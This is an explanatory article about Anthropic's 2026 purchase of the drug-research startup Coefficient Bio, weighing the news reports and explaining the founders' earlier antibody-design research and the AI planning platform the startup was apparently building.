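# Anthropic's purchase of the drug-research startup Coefficient Bio

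## What did Anthropic buy, and how is it known?

In early April 2026, journalists reported that Anthropic, the San Francisco company behind the Claude AI models, had bought Coefficient Bio, a New York startup building AI for drug research. Coefficient Bio was less than a year old, had fewer than ten employees and had told the public almost nothing about its work. Anthropic declined to comment at the time, but has since confirmed the purchase by naming it in the prospectus for its stock market listing. It paid just over $400 million in its own shares, although that figure came from sources other than Anthropic.

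### The buyer and the startup

Former employees of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text. They can answer questions, write code and, when connected to other software, carry out long tasks with little supervision. Drug companies were using Claude well before the purchase. BioSpace's *AI Giant Anthropic Leans Into Life Sciences With $400M Coefficient Bio Catch* named Sanofi, Novo Nordisk and AbbVie among the customers. Anthropic is growing but unprofitable. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.3 billion and losses of more than $80.7 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026).

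Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and the public purpose in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. Anthropic was still a private company when it bought Coefficient Bio. It had completed a record-setting initial public offering by 20 November 2026, when CBS News published *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease*.

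Little is publicly known about Coefficient Bio because it operated in stealth, keeping its product and plans out of public view. In April, a BioSpace reporter found that the company's website had no information about its technology and its LinkedIn page listed only a handful of names. The reporter's email to the company bounced. Most later coverage repeats the outline from a report in The Information, a subscription technology news site, which said that Coefficient Bio was developing a platform on which AI would plan drug research, look for new drug opportunities and manage the strategy for getting a drug past regulators.

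### How a drug gets from an idea to approval

Those three tasks belong to different stages of drug development. A project usually begins with a target, which is a molecule in the body, most often a protein, that researchers believe plays a part in a disease. They then search for something that acts on it, such as a small chemical compound or an antibody (a protein that binds a specific target). Chemists and biologists make and test many versions, and the best becomes the candidate. Preclinical research covers all the work done on a possible drug in computers, cells and animals before any human trial, including the safety studies that regulators want to see.

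The company next asks for permission to test the candidate in people. In the United States it files an application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it may begin after 30 days if the agency does not object. Human trials usually run in three stages:

- Phase I, often with fewer than a hundred people, mainly tests safety and finds a tolerable dose.
- Phase II gives the drug to patients, perhaps a few hundred, and looks for first signs of an effect.
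- Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, in hundreds or thousands of patients, to prove that it works.

If the results hold up, the company submits everything to the regulator for review, which in the US usually takes about a year for a new drug. The whole process often takes more than ten years, and most candidates that enter Phase I never reach the market.

Looking for new opportunities comes at the start of this path. Regulatory strategy matters most once a company asks to test a drug in people, and research planning continues throughout.

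### The reports of April 2026

Muppidi and Palazzolo (2026) broke the news in The Information on Thursday 2 April, at 5:03 p.m. California time, in *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*. They relied on one unnamed person with knowledge of the deal, who gave them the rough price and the size of the staff and said the team would join Anthropic's healthcare and life sciences group. They used LinkedIn profiles for the founders' careers. BioSpace pointed out the next day that the person did not give an exact price or explain what Anthropic would gain from the startup.

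Better evidence than the single anonymous source arrived within a day. On 3 April, Eric Newcomer, an independent journalist who runs his own newsletter, reported on a letter from the venture capital firm Dimension to its limited partners, the outside investors whose money it manages (*Anthropic Buys Stealth Dimension-Backed Coefficient Bio in $400M+ Stock Deal*, 2026). Dimension had owned half of Coefficient Bio. According to the letter, Anthropic was paying just over $400 million in stock. Newcomer also named Eric Kauderer-Abrams as the head of the group that the team was joining. Dimension and Anthropic both declined to comment.

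The letter is the strongest evidence from April. Dimension was on the selling side and must have known the terms, and a fund manager who misstates a sale to its own investors risks serious trouble. Dimension did have a reason to present the result favorably, and it boasts in the letter about the return on its investment. Putting a dollar figure on shares that do not yet trade also takes some judgement. These are reasons to question the exact figure, but it's hard to see why Dimension would tell its investors about a sale that had not taken place.

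The technology news site TechCrunch also had its own sources close to the transaction, who confirmed that the deal had closed. They would not discuss the price, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic moves deeper into biotech with reported Coefficient Bio deal*. Fierce Biotech's *Anthropic acquires stealth AI startup Coefficient Bio in $400M deal* noted that PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies, listed a $400 million transaction on its page for the startup. But PitchBook's staff compile such pages partly from news coverage, so the entry may repeat The Information's number and can't be counted as independent confirmation.

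A smaller clue is the LinkedIn profile of Samuel Stanton, one of the founders, which already listed him as a full-time member of Anthropic's technical staff when BioSpace looked at it. It is the only piece of the April evidence in which a named person publicly describes his own job. It shows that he had moved to Anthropic, but he could have done so without Anthropic buying the company.

The evidence for the purchase comes from The Information's source, Dimension's letter and TechCrunch's sources, though these may not all be independent, because The Information and TechCrunch may have spoken to the same people. Only The Information's source and the letter give a price, and they agree closely, at "roughly" $400 million and "just over" $400 million. The evidence that Anthropic paid in stock comes mainly from the letter.

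Most other coverage that week drew on these reports. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reportedly acquires medical AI startup Coefficient Bio for $400M+* (2026) relied on Newcomer's account of the letter and added that this was Anthropic's third purchase in six months, after the task-automation startup Vercept and the developer of Bun, a tool for programmers. Fierce Biotech and BioSpace both asked Anthropic to confirm the deal and had no answer when they published. pharmaphorum's *AI giant Anthropic buys Coefficient Bio for $400m* said that Anthropic had not confirmed the deal.

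### Anthropic's own account

Anthropic grew more open about its biology work in the autumn. In an interview with Reuters on 15 September, Kauderer-Abrams confirmed that the company had built a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026), the resulting article, also cites two people familiar with the matter, who had already told Reuters about the lab.

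Anthropic then confirmed the purchase in writing on 26 October, in the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In a passage that pharmaphorum quoted the next day, the company said it had gained expertise in the life sciences by "hiring industry experts, building a molecular biology lab, acquiring Coefficient Bio", and working with industry partners. Its stated aim was to build the best tools for the industry.

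The prospectus is good evidence of the purchase, even though it mentions it in only three words in a list. Under US securities law, investors can sue a company and its directors over a materially false statement in a prospectus, so lawyers check the text line by line. Anthropic also had nothing to gain by inventing a small acquisition. The passage doesn't give the price or the form of payment. The evidence for "just over $400 million in stock" is still the April reporting, mainly Dimension's letter.

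### Details on which the reports differ

The April reports agree on the main facts and disagree on several smaller ones, mostly in minor ways. Only one of the differences is a plain error.

The evidence favors the view that the deal had already closed. TechCrunch's sources, who were close to the deal, said that it had, and Stanton's new job fits their account. BioSpace wrote that it was unclear when the companies planned to complete the deal, but it was describing what The Information's source had left out and had no evidence of its own that the deal was still open.

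Newcomer wrote on 3 April that Coefficient Bio was "formally founded only eight months ago", which points to about the start of August 2025. The Information's reporters wrote "last fall", and JBizNews' *Anthropic Acquires Stealth Startup Coefficient Bio For $400 Million* gave September 2025 without naming a source for the month. The word "formally" may explain the difference, because founders often register a company some weeks before they leave their jobs to work on it. Fierce Biotech reported that Nathan Frey, the chief technology officer, stayed with his previous employer until September. Coefficient Bio may therefore have been registered around August and started work in earnest in the autumn. This is an inference, which the company's registration papers would settle. For now, Newcomer's date is preferable because he had the half-owner's letter. On any of these dates, the company was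 between five and eight months old when the news broke.

Reports differ on how many people worked at Coefficient Bio. The Information's source said fewer than ten, Fierce Biotech cited a PitchBook figure of six, and pharmaphorum called it a nine-person company. Six may have been correct earlier, since databases are often out of date on startups that are hiring, and Stanton had been recruiting on social media in January. "Fewer than ten" is the safest figure because it is consistent with both of the others. Any estimate of the price per employee depends heavily on which count is used.

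The press has described four people as founders of Coefficient Bio, but no single report names all four. The Information wrote that the co-founders "include" Aris Theologis and Nathan Frey, which allows for others. BioSpace named Frey and Stanton as the co-founders and described Theologis only as chief executive. Fierce Biotech named Theologis, Frey and Joyce Hong as founders.

| Person | Role at Coefficient Bio | Earlier employers | Who reported them as a founder |
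|---|---|---|---|
| Aris Theologis | Chief executive | Evozyne, Paragon Biosciences | The Information, Fierce Biotech, pharmaphorum |
| Nathan Frey | Chief technology officer | Genentech (Prescient Design) | The Information, Fierce Biotech, BioSpace, pharmaphorum, JBizNews |
| Samuel Stanton | No title reported | Genentech (Prescient Design) | Newcomer, BioSpace, pharmaphorum, JBizNews |
| Joyce Hong | No title reported | Roivant Sciences | Fierce Biotech |

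Most likely, all four were founders and each reporter found some of them. The evidence is weakest for Hong, with only one article and a LinkedIn profile to support it. Pharmaphorum adds a little indirect support for her place on the team. It mentioned former staff of Roivant, a drug company, among the employees, and Hong is the only person in any of the reports with that background. Two of the four had fairly clear roles. Theologis came from the business side, having been chief business officer of the biotechnology company Evozyne, where by his own account he set up a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia. Frey ran the technology. None of the reports gives a title for Stanton, a machine-learning researcher, or for Hong, who had spent nearly five years as a principal at Roivant.

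Frey used to work at Genentech, as most of the reports say. Fierce Biotech wrote that he had been a principal scientist at Biogen, which is a separate company. TechInformed found that Frey's personal website describes him as a former group leader and principal scientist at Prescient Design, Genentech's machine-learning unit for drug design. The Information's reporters saw the same employer on his LinkedIn profile. Fierce Biotech got the job title right, so the writer probably had the right job in mind and typed the wrong company. The error matters more than most because Prescient Design is where Frey and Stanton did the research that made them worth hiring.

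## Who founded Coefficient Bio, and what had they built before?

Nathan Frey and Samuel Stanton spent about three years at Prescient Design before Coefficient Bio and published much of their work there. The startup released almost nothing, so these papers are the best public evidence of the expertise Anthropic hired. They cover how to generate new antibodies on a computer and how to choose which ones to test in the laboratory. Aris Theologis and Joyce Hong came from the business side, and much less is publicly known about their work.

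### The founders' careers

Frey earned physics degrees at the University of Missouri and Boston University and a doctorate in materials science at the University of Pennsylvania, then took a research post at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory Supercomputing Center. He joined Prescient Design in June 2022, according to his Genentech staff profile, *Nathan Frey*. From 2024 he led its work on foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

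Frey's 2025 CV mentions a project team of 15 scientists and engineers. It also describes work that isn't in the antibody papers: his group applied language models and "agentic workflows", in which AI carries out a chain of tasks, to everything from portfolio strategy and target selection to clinical trial design. This work is close to what Coefficient Bio later set out to do, and probably explains the startup better than the antibody research does. But people write CVs to impress, and outsiders can check the papers but not most of the figures in this CV.

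Stanton joined Prescient Design in the same month as Frey, while finishing a doctorate at New York University (NYU), according to Genentech's *Samuel Stanton*. He had studied applied mathematics in Denver and operations research at Cornell. His CV lists a thesis titled "Probabilistic Machine Learning for Online Decision-Making" and internships at Amazon and the US National Security Agency. He studied how a system should act when each new piece of information is expensive, which suited drug research well.

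Prescient Design was also a startup until Genentech bought it in 2021, according to Genentech's page *Daniel Berenberg*. Berenberg, an engineer who joined Genentech through the purchase, was later a joint first author of Frey's best-known paper.

Paragon Biosciences, where Theologis was a vice president according to Fierce Biotech, founded his other earlier employer, Evozyne, in 2020 to engineer proteins for medicine and industry. By early 2023 Evozyne's partners included the Japanese drug maker Takeda, according to the company (Evozyne, 2023). In January 2023 Evozyne announced an AI model for designing therapeutic proteins, which it had developed with Nvidia through a partnership that Theologis says he set up. He therefore had experience selling AI protein design to large companies. The public record on Hong stops at her years at Roivant, and no report describes her duties there.

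### How walk-jump sampling designs an antibody

Frey's best-known work is a method for generating new antibody sequences. *Protein Discovery with Discrete Walk-Jump Sampling* (Frey, Berenberg and colleagues, 2023) described the method and won an outstanding paper award in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine-learning conferences.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and biologists write it as a string of letters. Just ten positions allow 20^10, or about ten trillion, different strings. Most random strings of full length don't fold into a stable protein, so the designer has to find the rare ones that work.

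Image generators search a similarly huge space by nudging every pixel a little in a promising direction. Letters don't allow this, because no amino acid lies a few percent of the way from glycine (G) to alanine (A). Walk-jump sampling gets around the problem by blurring the letters with noise, searching among the blurred sequences and sharpening the result at the end. It has five steps:

1. Turn the sequence into a list of numbers, x. Each position becomes a row of 21 numbers, one for each amino acid and one for a gap. The letter that is present gets a 1 and the others get 0. The heavy and light chains of an antibody, once aligned to a standard length, have 297 positions between them, so x has 6,237 numbers.
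2. Add noise: y = x + σε. Here ε is a list of random draws from a bell curve and σ sets how strong the noise is.
3. Train a model on the noisy sequences. It gives every y an energy f(y), and the probability p(y) is proportional to e^(−f(y)), so likely sequences have low energy. Training lowers the energy of noisy real antibodies and raises the energy of samples that the model produces itself.
4. Walk. Start from random numbers and take many small steps, each partly downhill in energy and partly random: new y = y − δ∇f(y) + √(2δ)ε. The symbol ∇ means the slope and δ is the step size. Mathematicians call this Langevin sampling.
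5. Jump. Remove the noise in one go with x̂ = y + σ²∇log p(y), then pick the largest number in each row to get back to letters.

The jump formula follows from simple calculus. Many clean sequences could have produced a given noisy sequence y. For bell-curve noise, the slope of log p(y) equals (m − y)/σ², where m is the average of those clean sequences, weighted by how likely each is to be the original. Multiplying the slope by σ² and adding y gives m, which is the best guess at the original. Frey and colleagues trained a second network to estimate this slope by giving it noisy sequences and penalizing the distance between its guesses and the originals.

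As a toy example, suppose the training data held only two sequences, GFY and AFY. We start from GFY with σ = 0.5 and track the numbers for A and G in the first position, the only place the sequences differ. The noise happens to add 0.30 to the number for A and subtract 0.40 from the number for G. One walking step with δ = 0.1 then combines a slight pull back towards G with a random push away from it.

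| Stage | Number for A | Number for G | What a jump from here would give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sequence GFY | 0 | 1 | – |
| After adding noise | 0.30 | 0.60 | G 0.77, A 0.23: GFY |
| After one walking step | 0.68 | 0.31 | G 0.19, A 0.81: AFY |

The walk has moved from one valid sequence to the other, passing through points that correspond to no real protein. With two training examples, the jump can only return one of those two. A network trained on a large database of antibodies learns patterns common to many of them, so it can also produce new sequences.

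The noise makes this crossing possible. Without it, the probability sits in isolated spikes on the valid sequences, and a walker on one spike has no slope to follow to the next. Noise spreads each spike into a hill, and enough noise makes the hills overlap. In the toy case with σ = 0.5, the probability density halfway between GFY and AFY is 72% of its height at either one. With σ = 0.1, it is less than one ten-billionth of that height.

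Frey and colleagues used the distances between real antibody sequences to estimate how much noise makes the noisy versions of all the sequences overlap, and got a noise level (σ) of about 0.5. Their experimental results were consistent with this estimate. At σ = 0.1 the generated sequences had the wrong physical properties for antibodies, and at σ = 3 the noisy versions overlapped so much that the generated sequences were too alike. Their method, walk-jump sampling, needs only one noise level. Diffusion models, the technique behind most image generators, remove noise over many levels, and the one the team used for comparison took 1,000 steps. Walk-jump sampling produced a sequence in 65 milliseconds, while the diffusion model took 940 milliseconds.

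### What happened in the laboratory

The team then had a laboratory make its designs by putting the DNA for each antibody into cultured human cells. After seven days, the laboratory measured how much antibody the cells had produced. Designs often fail at this step, which biologists call expression. Of 277 designs, 270 (97%) expressed and could be purified. The rate was 42% for designs from an older kind of energy model, which the team had trained on sequences without noise. This difference is the best evidence that the smoothing works as the theory predicts.

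Expression doesn't show whether an antibody binds its target, so the team tested binding by redesigning part of the cancer drug trastuzumab (Herceptin). Trastuzumab binds HER2, a protein that some breast and stomach cancers carry in excess, and one short loop on its heavy chain is responsible for much of the binding. The researchers trained their model on about 9,000 versions of this loop that an earlier study had shown to bind HER2, then used it to generate new ones. In the first round of tests, 70% of the designs bound. Two diffusion methods from the same year reached 25% and 22% on the task, and filtering the designs raised the second method's rate to 57%.

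In the body of the paper, the 70% is the share of designs that bound HER2. The abstract has a stronger claim, that 70% of functional designs bound as well as known antibodies or better. On his CV, Frey uses the term "de novo" for antibodies from what appears to be the same method, but the paper uses that term only for design without any starting material and describes its own work as something else. The task was also fairly easy because the model had thousands of working examples for the same loop and the same target, while a company starting on a new disease would have none.

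The researchers also gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 15 of the known binders and asked it for more. A separate program predicted that 74% of GPT-4's unique suggestions would bind, compared with 96% for walk-jump sampling. GPT-4, a general chatbot from 2023, still did better than two of the specialized networks in the comparison, which scored 60% and 58%. The paper reports no laboratory test of GPT-4's designs.

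### Choosing which experiment to run next

Plausible antibodies are easy to generate but slow and expensive to test, so Stanton's research is mostly about choosing which tests to run when their number is limited. His main tool is Bayesian optimization. A model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The researcher runs the experiment with the most potential gain, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

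Choosing which antibody to test depends on the model's uncertainty as well as its prediction. Suppose the best antibody so far scores 10, and the model predicts 10 for candidate A, give or take 0.5, and 9 for candidate B, give or take 4. A has the higher predicted score but is unlikely to improve much on the current best. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected improvement over 10 is 0.2 points for A and 1.1 for B, so B is the better candidate to test.

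Ordinary Bayesian optimization can handle about ten adjustable numbers, but a protein of 200 amino acids has roughly 10^260 possible sequences. Stanton, Maddox and colleagues partly overcame this limit with a method called LaMBO, described in *Accelerating Bayesian Optimization for Biological Sequence Design with Denoising Autoencoders* (2022). They hid some of the amino acids in a known protein and trained a network to fill them in. The network represents the sequence as continuous numbers, which LaMBO adjusts towards a higher expected gain. The network then converts the adjusted numbers back into a sequence of amino acids.

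LaMBO can also optimize several properties at once, by looking for proteins that can't be improved on one property without getting worse on another. The team tested it on red fluorescent proteins, which biologists use as glowing labels in cells, aiming to make them brighter and more heat-resistant. In lab tests, three of the five starting proteins yielded useful new variants, and two of those three had a variant that beat the original on both properties. Results for the other two were inconclusive.

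At Genentech, Stanton and Frey worked with Stanton's old group at NYU. Gruver, Stanton and colleagues (2023), in *Protein Design with Guided Discrete Diffusion*, replaced LaMBO's fill-in network with a diffusion model, which is better at generating realistic sequences. At each denoising step, a second model that predicts binding or yield pulls the sequence towards higher scores, while a penalty keeps it close to what the diffusion model would have produced alone. The two are hard to balance. In the second of three laboratory rounds, the penalty was too weak, the program deleted parts of the antibody's framework, and expression dropped sharply. Expression recovered in the next round after the team strengthened the penalty and kept the sequence length constant.

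More surprisingly, Gruver and colleagues found that choosing good positions to edit helped much more than guiding the choice of letters. Antibody engineers often allow themselves only about eight edits, so that the antibody keeps binding to the same spot on its target. There are about 1.5 × 10^15 ways to choose eight positions out of 300, but only about 4 × 10^10 ways to fill them with letters. The team's program picks positions by checking which ones most influence the predicted score.

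The team tested 374 designs derived from 20 starting antibodies against four targets. In the last round of 56 designs, 99% expressed and 40% bound their target. Only 21% of those binders bound more tightly than their starting antibody. These percentages are averages across targets, but they suggest that the round produced about 22 binders, of which about five were improvements. The researchers called the laboratory work preliminary.

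Comparing these methods fairly in the laboratory can take months. In *Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms*, Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues (2024) proposed comparing them on artificial puzzles that a computer can score instantly. They named the puzzles Ehrlich functions, after the immunologist Paul Ehrlich. Each puzzle has a hidden set of patterns, with particular letters at particular distances from each other, and the program has to find a sequence that contains every pattern.

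A sequence's score is the product of the fractions of each pattern that it contains. If there are two four-letter patterns, a sequence with all of one and half of the other scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Because the fractions are multiplied, the effect of one change depends on the rest of the sequence, as it does in real proteins. A sequence that contains a forbidden pair of neighboring letters scores minus infinity, much as a protein that cells can't make gives no measurement.

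A setting called q controls how much feedback the program gets. At the highest value, every correct letter raises the score, and at the lowest, only a complete pattern does. Stanton and colleagues ran a standard genetic algorithm, which mutates and recombines its best sequences. It solved easy puzzles quickly but failed on hard ones even after more than 500 million attempts. With patterns of eight letters and q set to 2, raising the score can require four exact changes at once, and the algorithm usually made only one or two.

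A good score on these puzzles doesn't prove that a method works on real antibodies. The researchers admit that the puzzles leave out measurement errors and conflicting goals. But the puzzles take few resources to run and always have a known best answer. Stanton and Frey used them to test large language models in *Generalists vs. Specialists* (2024), and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) also relied on them.

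### Lab-in-the-loop

The largest project combined these lines of work. In *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning*, Frey, Hötzel and colleagues (2025) built a cycle in which generative models propose changes to an antibody, other models predict each variant's properties, and a ranking program selects which variants to make. The laboratory's measurements then go back into the models for the next round.

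They ran four rounds against four targets. EGFR and HER2 are growth receptors with a role in cancer, while IL-6 and OSM are signaling proteins involved in inflammation. The team began with eleven antibodies from immunized animals and tested more than 1,800 variants. For ten of the eleven, it found variants that bound 3 to 100 times better, according to the revised abstract of *Lab-in-the-loop therapeutic antibody design with deep learning*. The best bound at around 100 picomolar, which is tight enough for a drug. This figure is the concentration at which an antibody occupies half of its target, so a lower number means tighter binding.

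This evidence is stronger than that in the earlier papers because it covers several targets and far more designs. But in the first three rounds the team allowed at most 6, 8 and 12 changes to an antibody, and one comment on the preprint was that the results stay close to the originals. In another, a reader asked whether better binding would help in the clinic, where a drug can also fail because its makers chose the wrong target.

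The abstract reports gains of 3 to 100 times over the starting antibodies. Laboratories have improved antibodies for decades by making random mutations and keeping the best binders, and they often get large gains too. To show that AI did better than this older approach, a team would have to run both from the same starting points. In his CV, Frey credits his patent filings with gains of 10 to 100 times over the best laboratory techniques, a bolder claim than the abstract makes. According to Stanton's CV as of 2025, the journal *Nature Biotechnology* had asked for minor revisions to the paper.

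### How these results compare with current models

The binding tests in these papers all relied on antibodies that already bound the target. The field has since moved on to the much harder task of designing binders from scratch. In *Drug-like antibodies with low immunogenicity in human panels designed with Latent-X2* (2025), the company Latent Labs reported success on half of 18 targets, after testing only 4 to 24 designs for each target and type of molecule. Some of the designs also provoked little immune reaction in samples from human donors. The 50% can't be compared with the 70% for walk-jump sampling, because the first is a share of targets and the second is a share of designs against one well-studied target.

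In June 2026, the Institute for Protein Design's *Custom computing for the next generation of protein design* called it routine to design proteins that fold as planned and stick to a chosen target. The institute, at the University of Washington, is the source of much of this technology and has an interest in making this claim, but Latent-X2's results also support it.

The July 2026 survey *Discrete Diffusion Models* treats the guided diffusion of Gruver, Stanton and Frey as a general way to steer protein design, and lists later work on antibodies and therapeutic peptides that uses the same idea. But the methods from 2022 to 2024 are no longer the leading tools, and by April 2026 Anthropic had little reason to pay for them.

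### Who did the work, and who owns it

Frey and Stanton developed their earlier methods with many other people, so Anthropic could not have acquired those methods just by buying Coefficient Bio. The walk-jump sampling paper has 13 authors, guided diffusion has nine and lab-in-the-loop has 64. Frey and Stanton were among the leading authors on the lab-in-the-loop paper, but so were three colleagues whom no report on Coefficient Bio mentions. Genentech's antibody engineers did the laboratory work that gave the results their value. Saeed Saremi and Aapo Hyvärinen published the basic walk-and-jump idea in 2019 for data other than sequences, and Saremi is a co-author of the antibody paper. LaMBO came out of NYU and the biotech company BigHat Biosciences before Stanton joined Genentech.

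The papers, the code for walk-jump sampling, and LBSTER are all public. LBSTER is a library for modeling biological sequences, and Frey led its development at Prescient Design, according to TechInformed. Frey's CV lists four provisional patent applications from his time at Genentech. Employment contracts in the industry normally give such inventions to the employer, and nothing suggests that the startup had a license to them.

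The founders could take their experience with them. They know which settings ruin an antibody, how many designs to order in a round, and how to get biologists and programmers to trust each other's results. Little of this knowledge fits in a paper. It is valuable to a company that wants to build AI for drug research, but its value is hard for outsiders to measure and depends on the people staying.

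Frey and Stanton were among several researchers who left Genentech. In *Anthropic’s $400M acquisition of Coefficient Bio signals a deeper push*, an article in the trade magazine R&D World, Buntz (2026) reports that most of Coefficient Bio's staff were former Genentech computational biologists and describes an exodus of such researchers into AI startups. Kyunghyun Cho, who co-wrote the walk-jump, guided diffusion, Ehrlich and lab-in-the-loop papers, left in January 2026. Arvind Rajpal, who ran Genentech's research on antibodies and other large molecules and co-wrote the guided diffusion paper, is now an executive at Xaira Therapeutics, an AI drug company that launched in April 2024 with $1 billion.

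"Exodus" may be too strong a word for this evidence. Buntz also cites at least 489 job cuts at Genentech in 2025, but doesn't say how many affected computational biologists. Xaira's chief executive, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, was once Genentech's chief scientific officer, but he left in 2011 and led two universities before joining Xaira. Rajpal and the team at Coefficient Bio are the clearer cases.

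## What was Coefficient Bio building?

Coefficient Bio was most likely building a software platform on which AI agents would plan drug programs, from the first idea to the talks with regulators. There is little evidence about the platform, because the company had released nothing when Anthropic bought it. An agent is a language model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as databases and code. Tests published in 2026 suggest that agents could already help with much of the work of planning a drug program but were too unreliable to make the main decisions alone.

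### What the company told the public

The startup had no publicly known product and had disclosed no revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic just paid $400 million for a startup*. Its website was nearly empty, and Buntz found that its LinkedIn overview read "Building for the future."

The most specific description is still the one sentence in The Information about a platform for planning research, finding new drug opportunities and dealing with regulators. Newcomer wrote in grander terms that the company was working on AI models for biological research and pursuing "artificial superintelligence for science", which would mean AI that outperforms the best human scientists. Stanton was just as ambitious in a recruiting post on X in January 2026, promising to bring the drug industry into "the Intelligence Age" and to change "how the industry learns and makes decisions".

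The Information wrote that the company "was developing" a platform, but Buntz and The Next Web later wrote that it "had built" one, which made the product sound more finished. Both also wrote of new drug candidates where The Information had written of new drug opportunities, a broader term that can include a neglected disease or a new use for an old drug. Buntz credits his description to The Information, so he was probably paraphrasing loosely rather than reporting new facts.

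### A platform or new biological models?

If The Information is right, Coefficient Bio wanted AI to do the everyday planning work of a drug company, and a general language model such as Claude could have done most of the reasoning. But the company may instead have been training biological models from scratch on data such as protein sequences, as Frey and Stanton had done at Genentech.

Newcomer's phrase "AI models for biological research" fits a company building new models better, and it deserves some weight because he had Dimension's letter. Buntz wrote that the team was building biology-specific models "from the ground up", but he gave no source for this, and the same article repeats The Information's account of the platform. TechInformed pointed to the founders' public code and papers on protein models. These are good evidence of the founders' skills, but most date from their time at Prescient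 Design, so they are weak evidence of what the founders planned to build at Coefficient.

On balance, the evidence favors the platform. The particular tasks named by The Information's source don't include protein design. Stanton's post was about how companies make decisions, which is also the subject of the "agentic workflows" on Frey's CV. The team's makeup also supports this, since Theologis and Hong came from the business side and would have had less to do at a company that only trained protein models.

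Coefficient Bio may well have been both training its own models and building a platform. Fewer than ten people would have struggled to train a very large model in eight months, but they could have trained small ones like those in the founders' papers. A platform could also use such models as tools, with a general model calling them when needed.

### What the three tasks involve

**Planning research.** Planning drug research means deciding which experiments to run, in what order, and when to give up. *Do AI-Native Biotechs Need Departments?* (Wang, 2026) describes how drug companies divide this work among departments such as biology, clinical development, manufacturing and finance, with an investment committee weighing their advice.

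Changing only the order of tests can save money. Suppose a drug candidate has to pass a $1 million safety test, which 30% of candidates fail, and a $5 million animal study, which 40% fail. If the safety test comes first, the average cost is $4.5 million, because only 70% of candidates go on to the animal study. If the animal study comes first, the average is $5.6 million. An AI planner would have to estimate these failure rates from the literature and the company's own data, update them after every result, and recommend stopping once the remaining chance of success no longer justified the cost.

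**Finding opportunities.** Scientists look for evidence that a target causes a disease, for example in the genes of people who have it. Their commercial colleagues check how well existing treatments work, how many patients need something better, what competitors are testing and who owns the patents. Semaglutide, a diabetes drug that Novo Nordisk also developed for obesity, is a famous example of the best opportunities, which pass all of these checks. An AI system could read far more papers, patents and trial records than any team, but it would have to distinguish a real gap in the market from an idea that others had dropped for good reason.

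**Managing regulatory strategy** means working out which trials an agency will want, what each should measure and which documents the application must include. Specialists study guidelines and past approvals, and meet the agency to check their plan before an expensive trial begins.

Past approvals can be misleading because the rules change. Cancer researchers traditionally raised the dose of a new drug until the side effects became too severe, then used the highest dose patients could tolerate. Under its Project Optimus initiative, the FDA now wants them to look for the dose that best balances benefit and harm. Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *TrialDesignBench* that most recorded trials are therefore no longer a reliable guide to designing new ones. An AI system trained mainly on old trials would tend to recommend outdated designs.

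### Why better planning is worth money

Human trials cost so much that a small improvement in planning can pay for a lot of software. The following example is illustrative and treats a dollar in ten years as equal to a dollar today.

Suppose Phase II costs $60 million and succeeds 30% of the time. Phase III costs $200 million and succeeds 60% of the time, and an approved drug is worth $1.5 billion. In millions of dollars, the expected value at the start of Phase II is:

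−60 + 0.3 × (−200 + 0.6 × 1,500) = 150

A drug that passes Phase II is worth $700 million on average, after subtracting the cost of Phase III. Each extra percentage point in the chance of passing Phase II therefore adds $7 million. Raising that chance from 30% to 35%, perhaps by choosing a better dose or more suitable patients, adds $35 million.

Planning can also help by stopping bad drugs early. The last two rows of the table add a $5 million experiment before Phase II.

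| Plan | Calculation ($ million) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | −60 + 0.30 × 700 | $150 million |
| Phase II succeeds 35% of the time | −60 + 0.35 × 700 | $185 million |
| The experiment stops half of the drugs that would fail Phase II | −5 − 0.65 × 60 + 0.30 × 700 | $166 million |
| The experiment also stops 5% of the drugs that would pass | −5 − 0.635 × 60 + 0.285 × 700 | $156 million |

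Wrongly stopping one in twenty good drugs eliminates more than half of the experiment's benefit. In this example, a company wastes $60 million if it takes a drug that will fail into Phase II, but loses $640 million in expected value if it drops one that would have passed. For patients, the greater risk is that a harmful drug goes ahead. PharmaVoice, a trade news site, describes an AI agent that wrongly reported a toxicity problem, which a researcher considered less dangerous than missing a real one.

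Discounting makes all of these figures smaller. If Phase III starts two years after Phase II and approval comes four years after that, a discount rate of 10% a year cuts the original $150 million to about $43 million. The gain from the higher success rate falls from $35 million to about $17 million, which is still a lot for one drug.

Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads the Anthropic group that Coefficient Bio's staff joined, thinks there is a lot of room for improvement. In SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, he attributes two-thirds of clinical failures to companies failing to identify the patients who would respond. He has an incentive to give a high figure, because Anthropic sells tools for this work. But if he is right and the same share applies in Phase II, preventing one in ten of those failures would raise the success rate in the example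 from 30% to almost 35%.

### How well AI agents can do this work

The review *AI Agents in Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that early users of AI agents cut some tasks from months to hours. Speed is less useful if the agents' decisions are wrong, and several groups tested the quality of those decisions in 2026. Most of these tests score the AI working alone. A perspective in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, which PharmaVoice summarizes, argued that tests should increasingly measure whether researchers make better decisions with AI's help.

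*TxBench-PP* (Le, Ramasamy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents data files from 100 points in preclinical research where a scientist would have to draw a conclusion. It included many tasks designed to catch models that rely on memorized facts. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, passed 59.3% of its attempts but got only 41 of the 100 tasks right on all three attempts.

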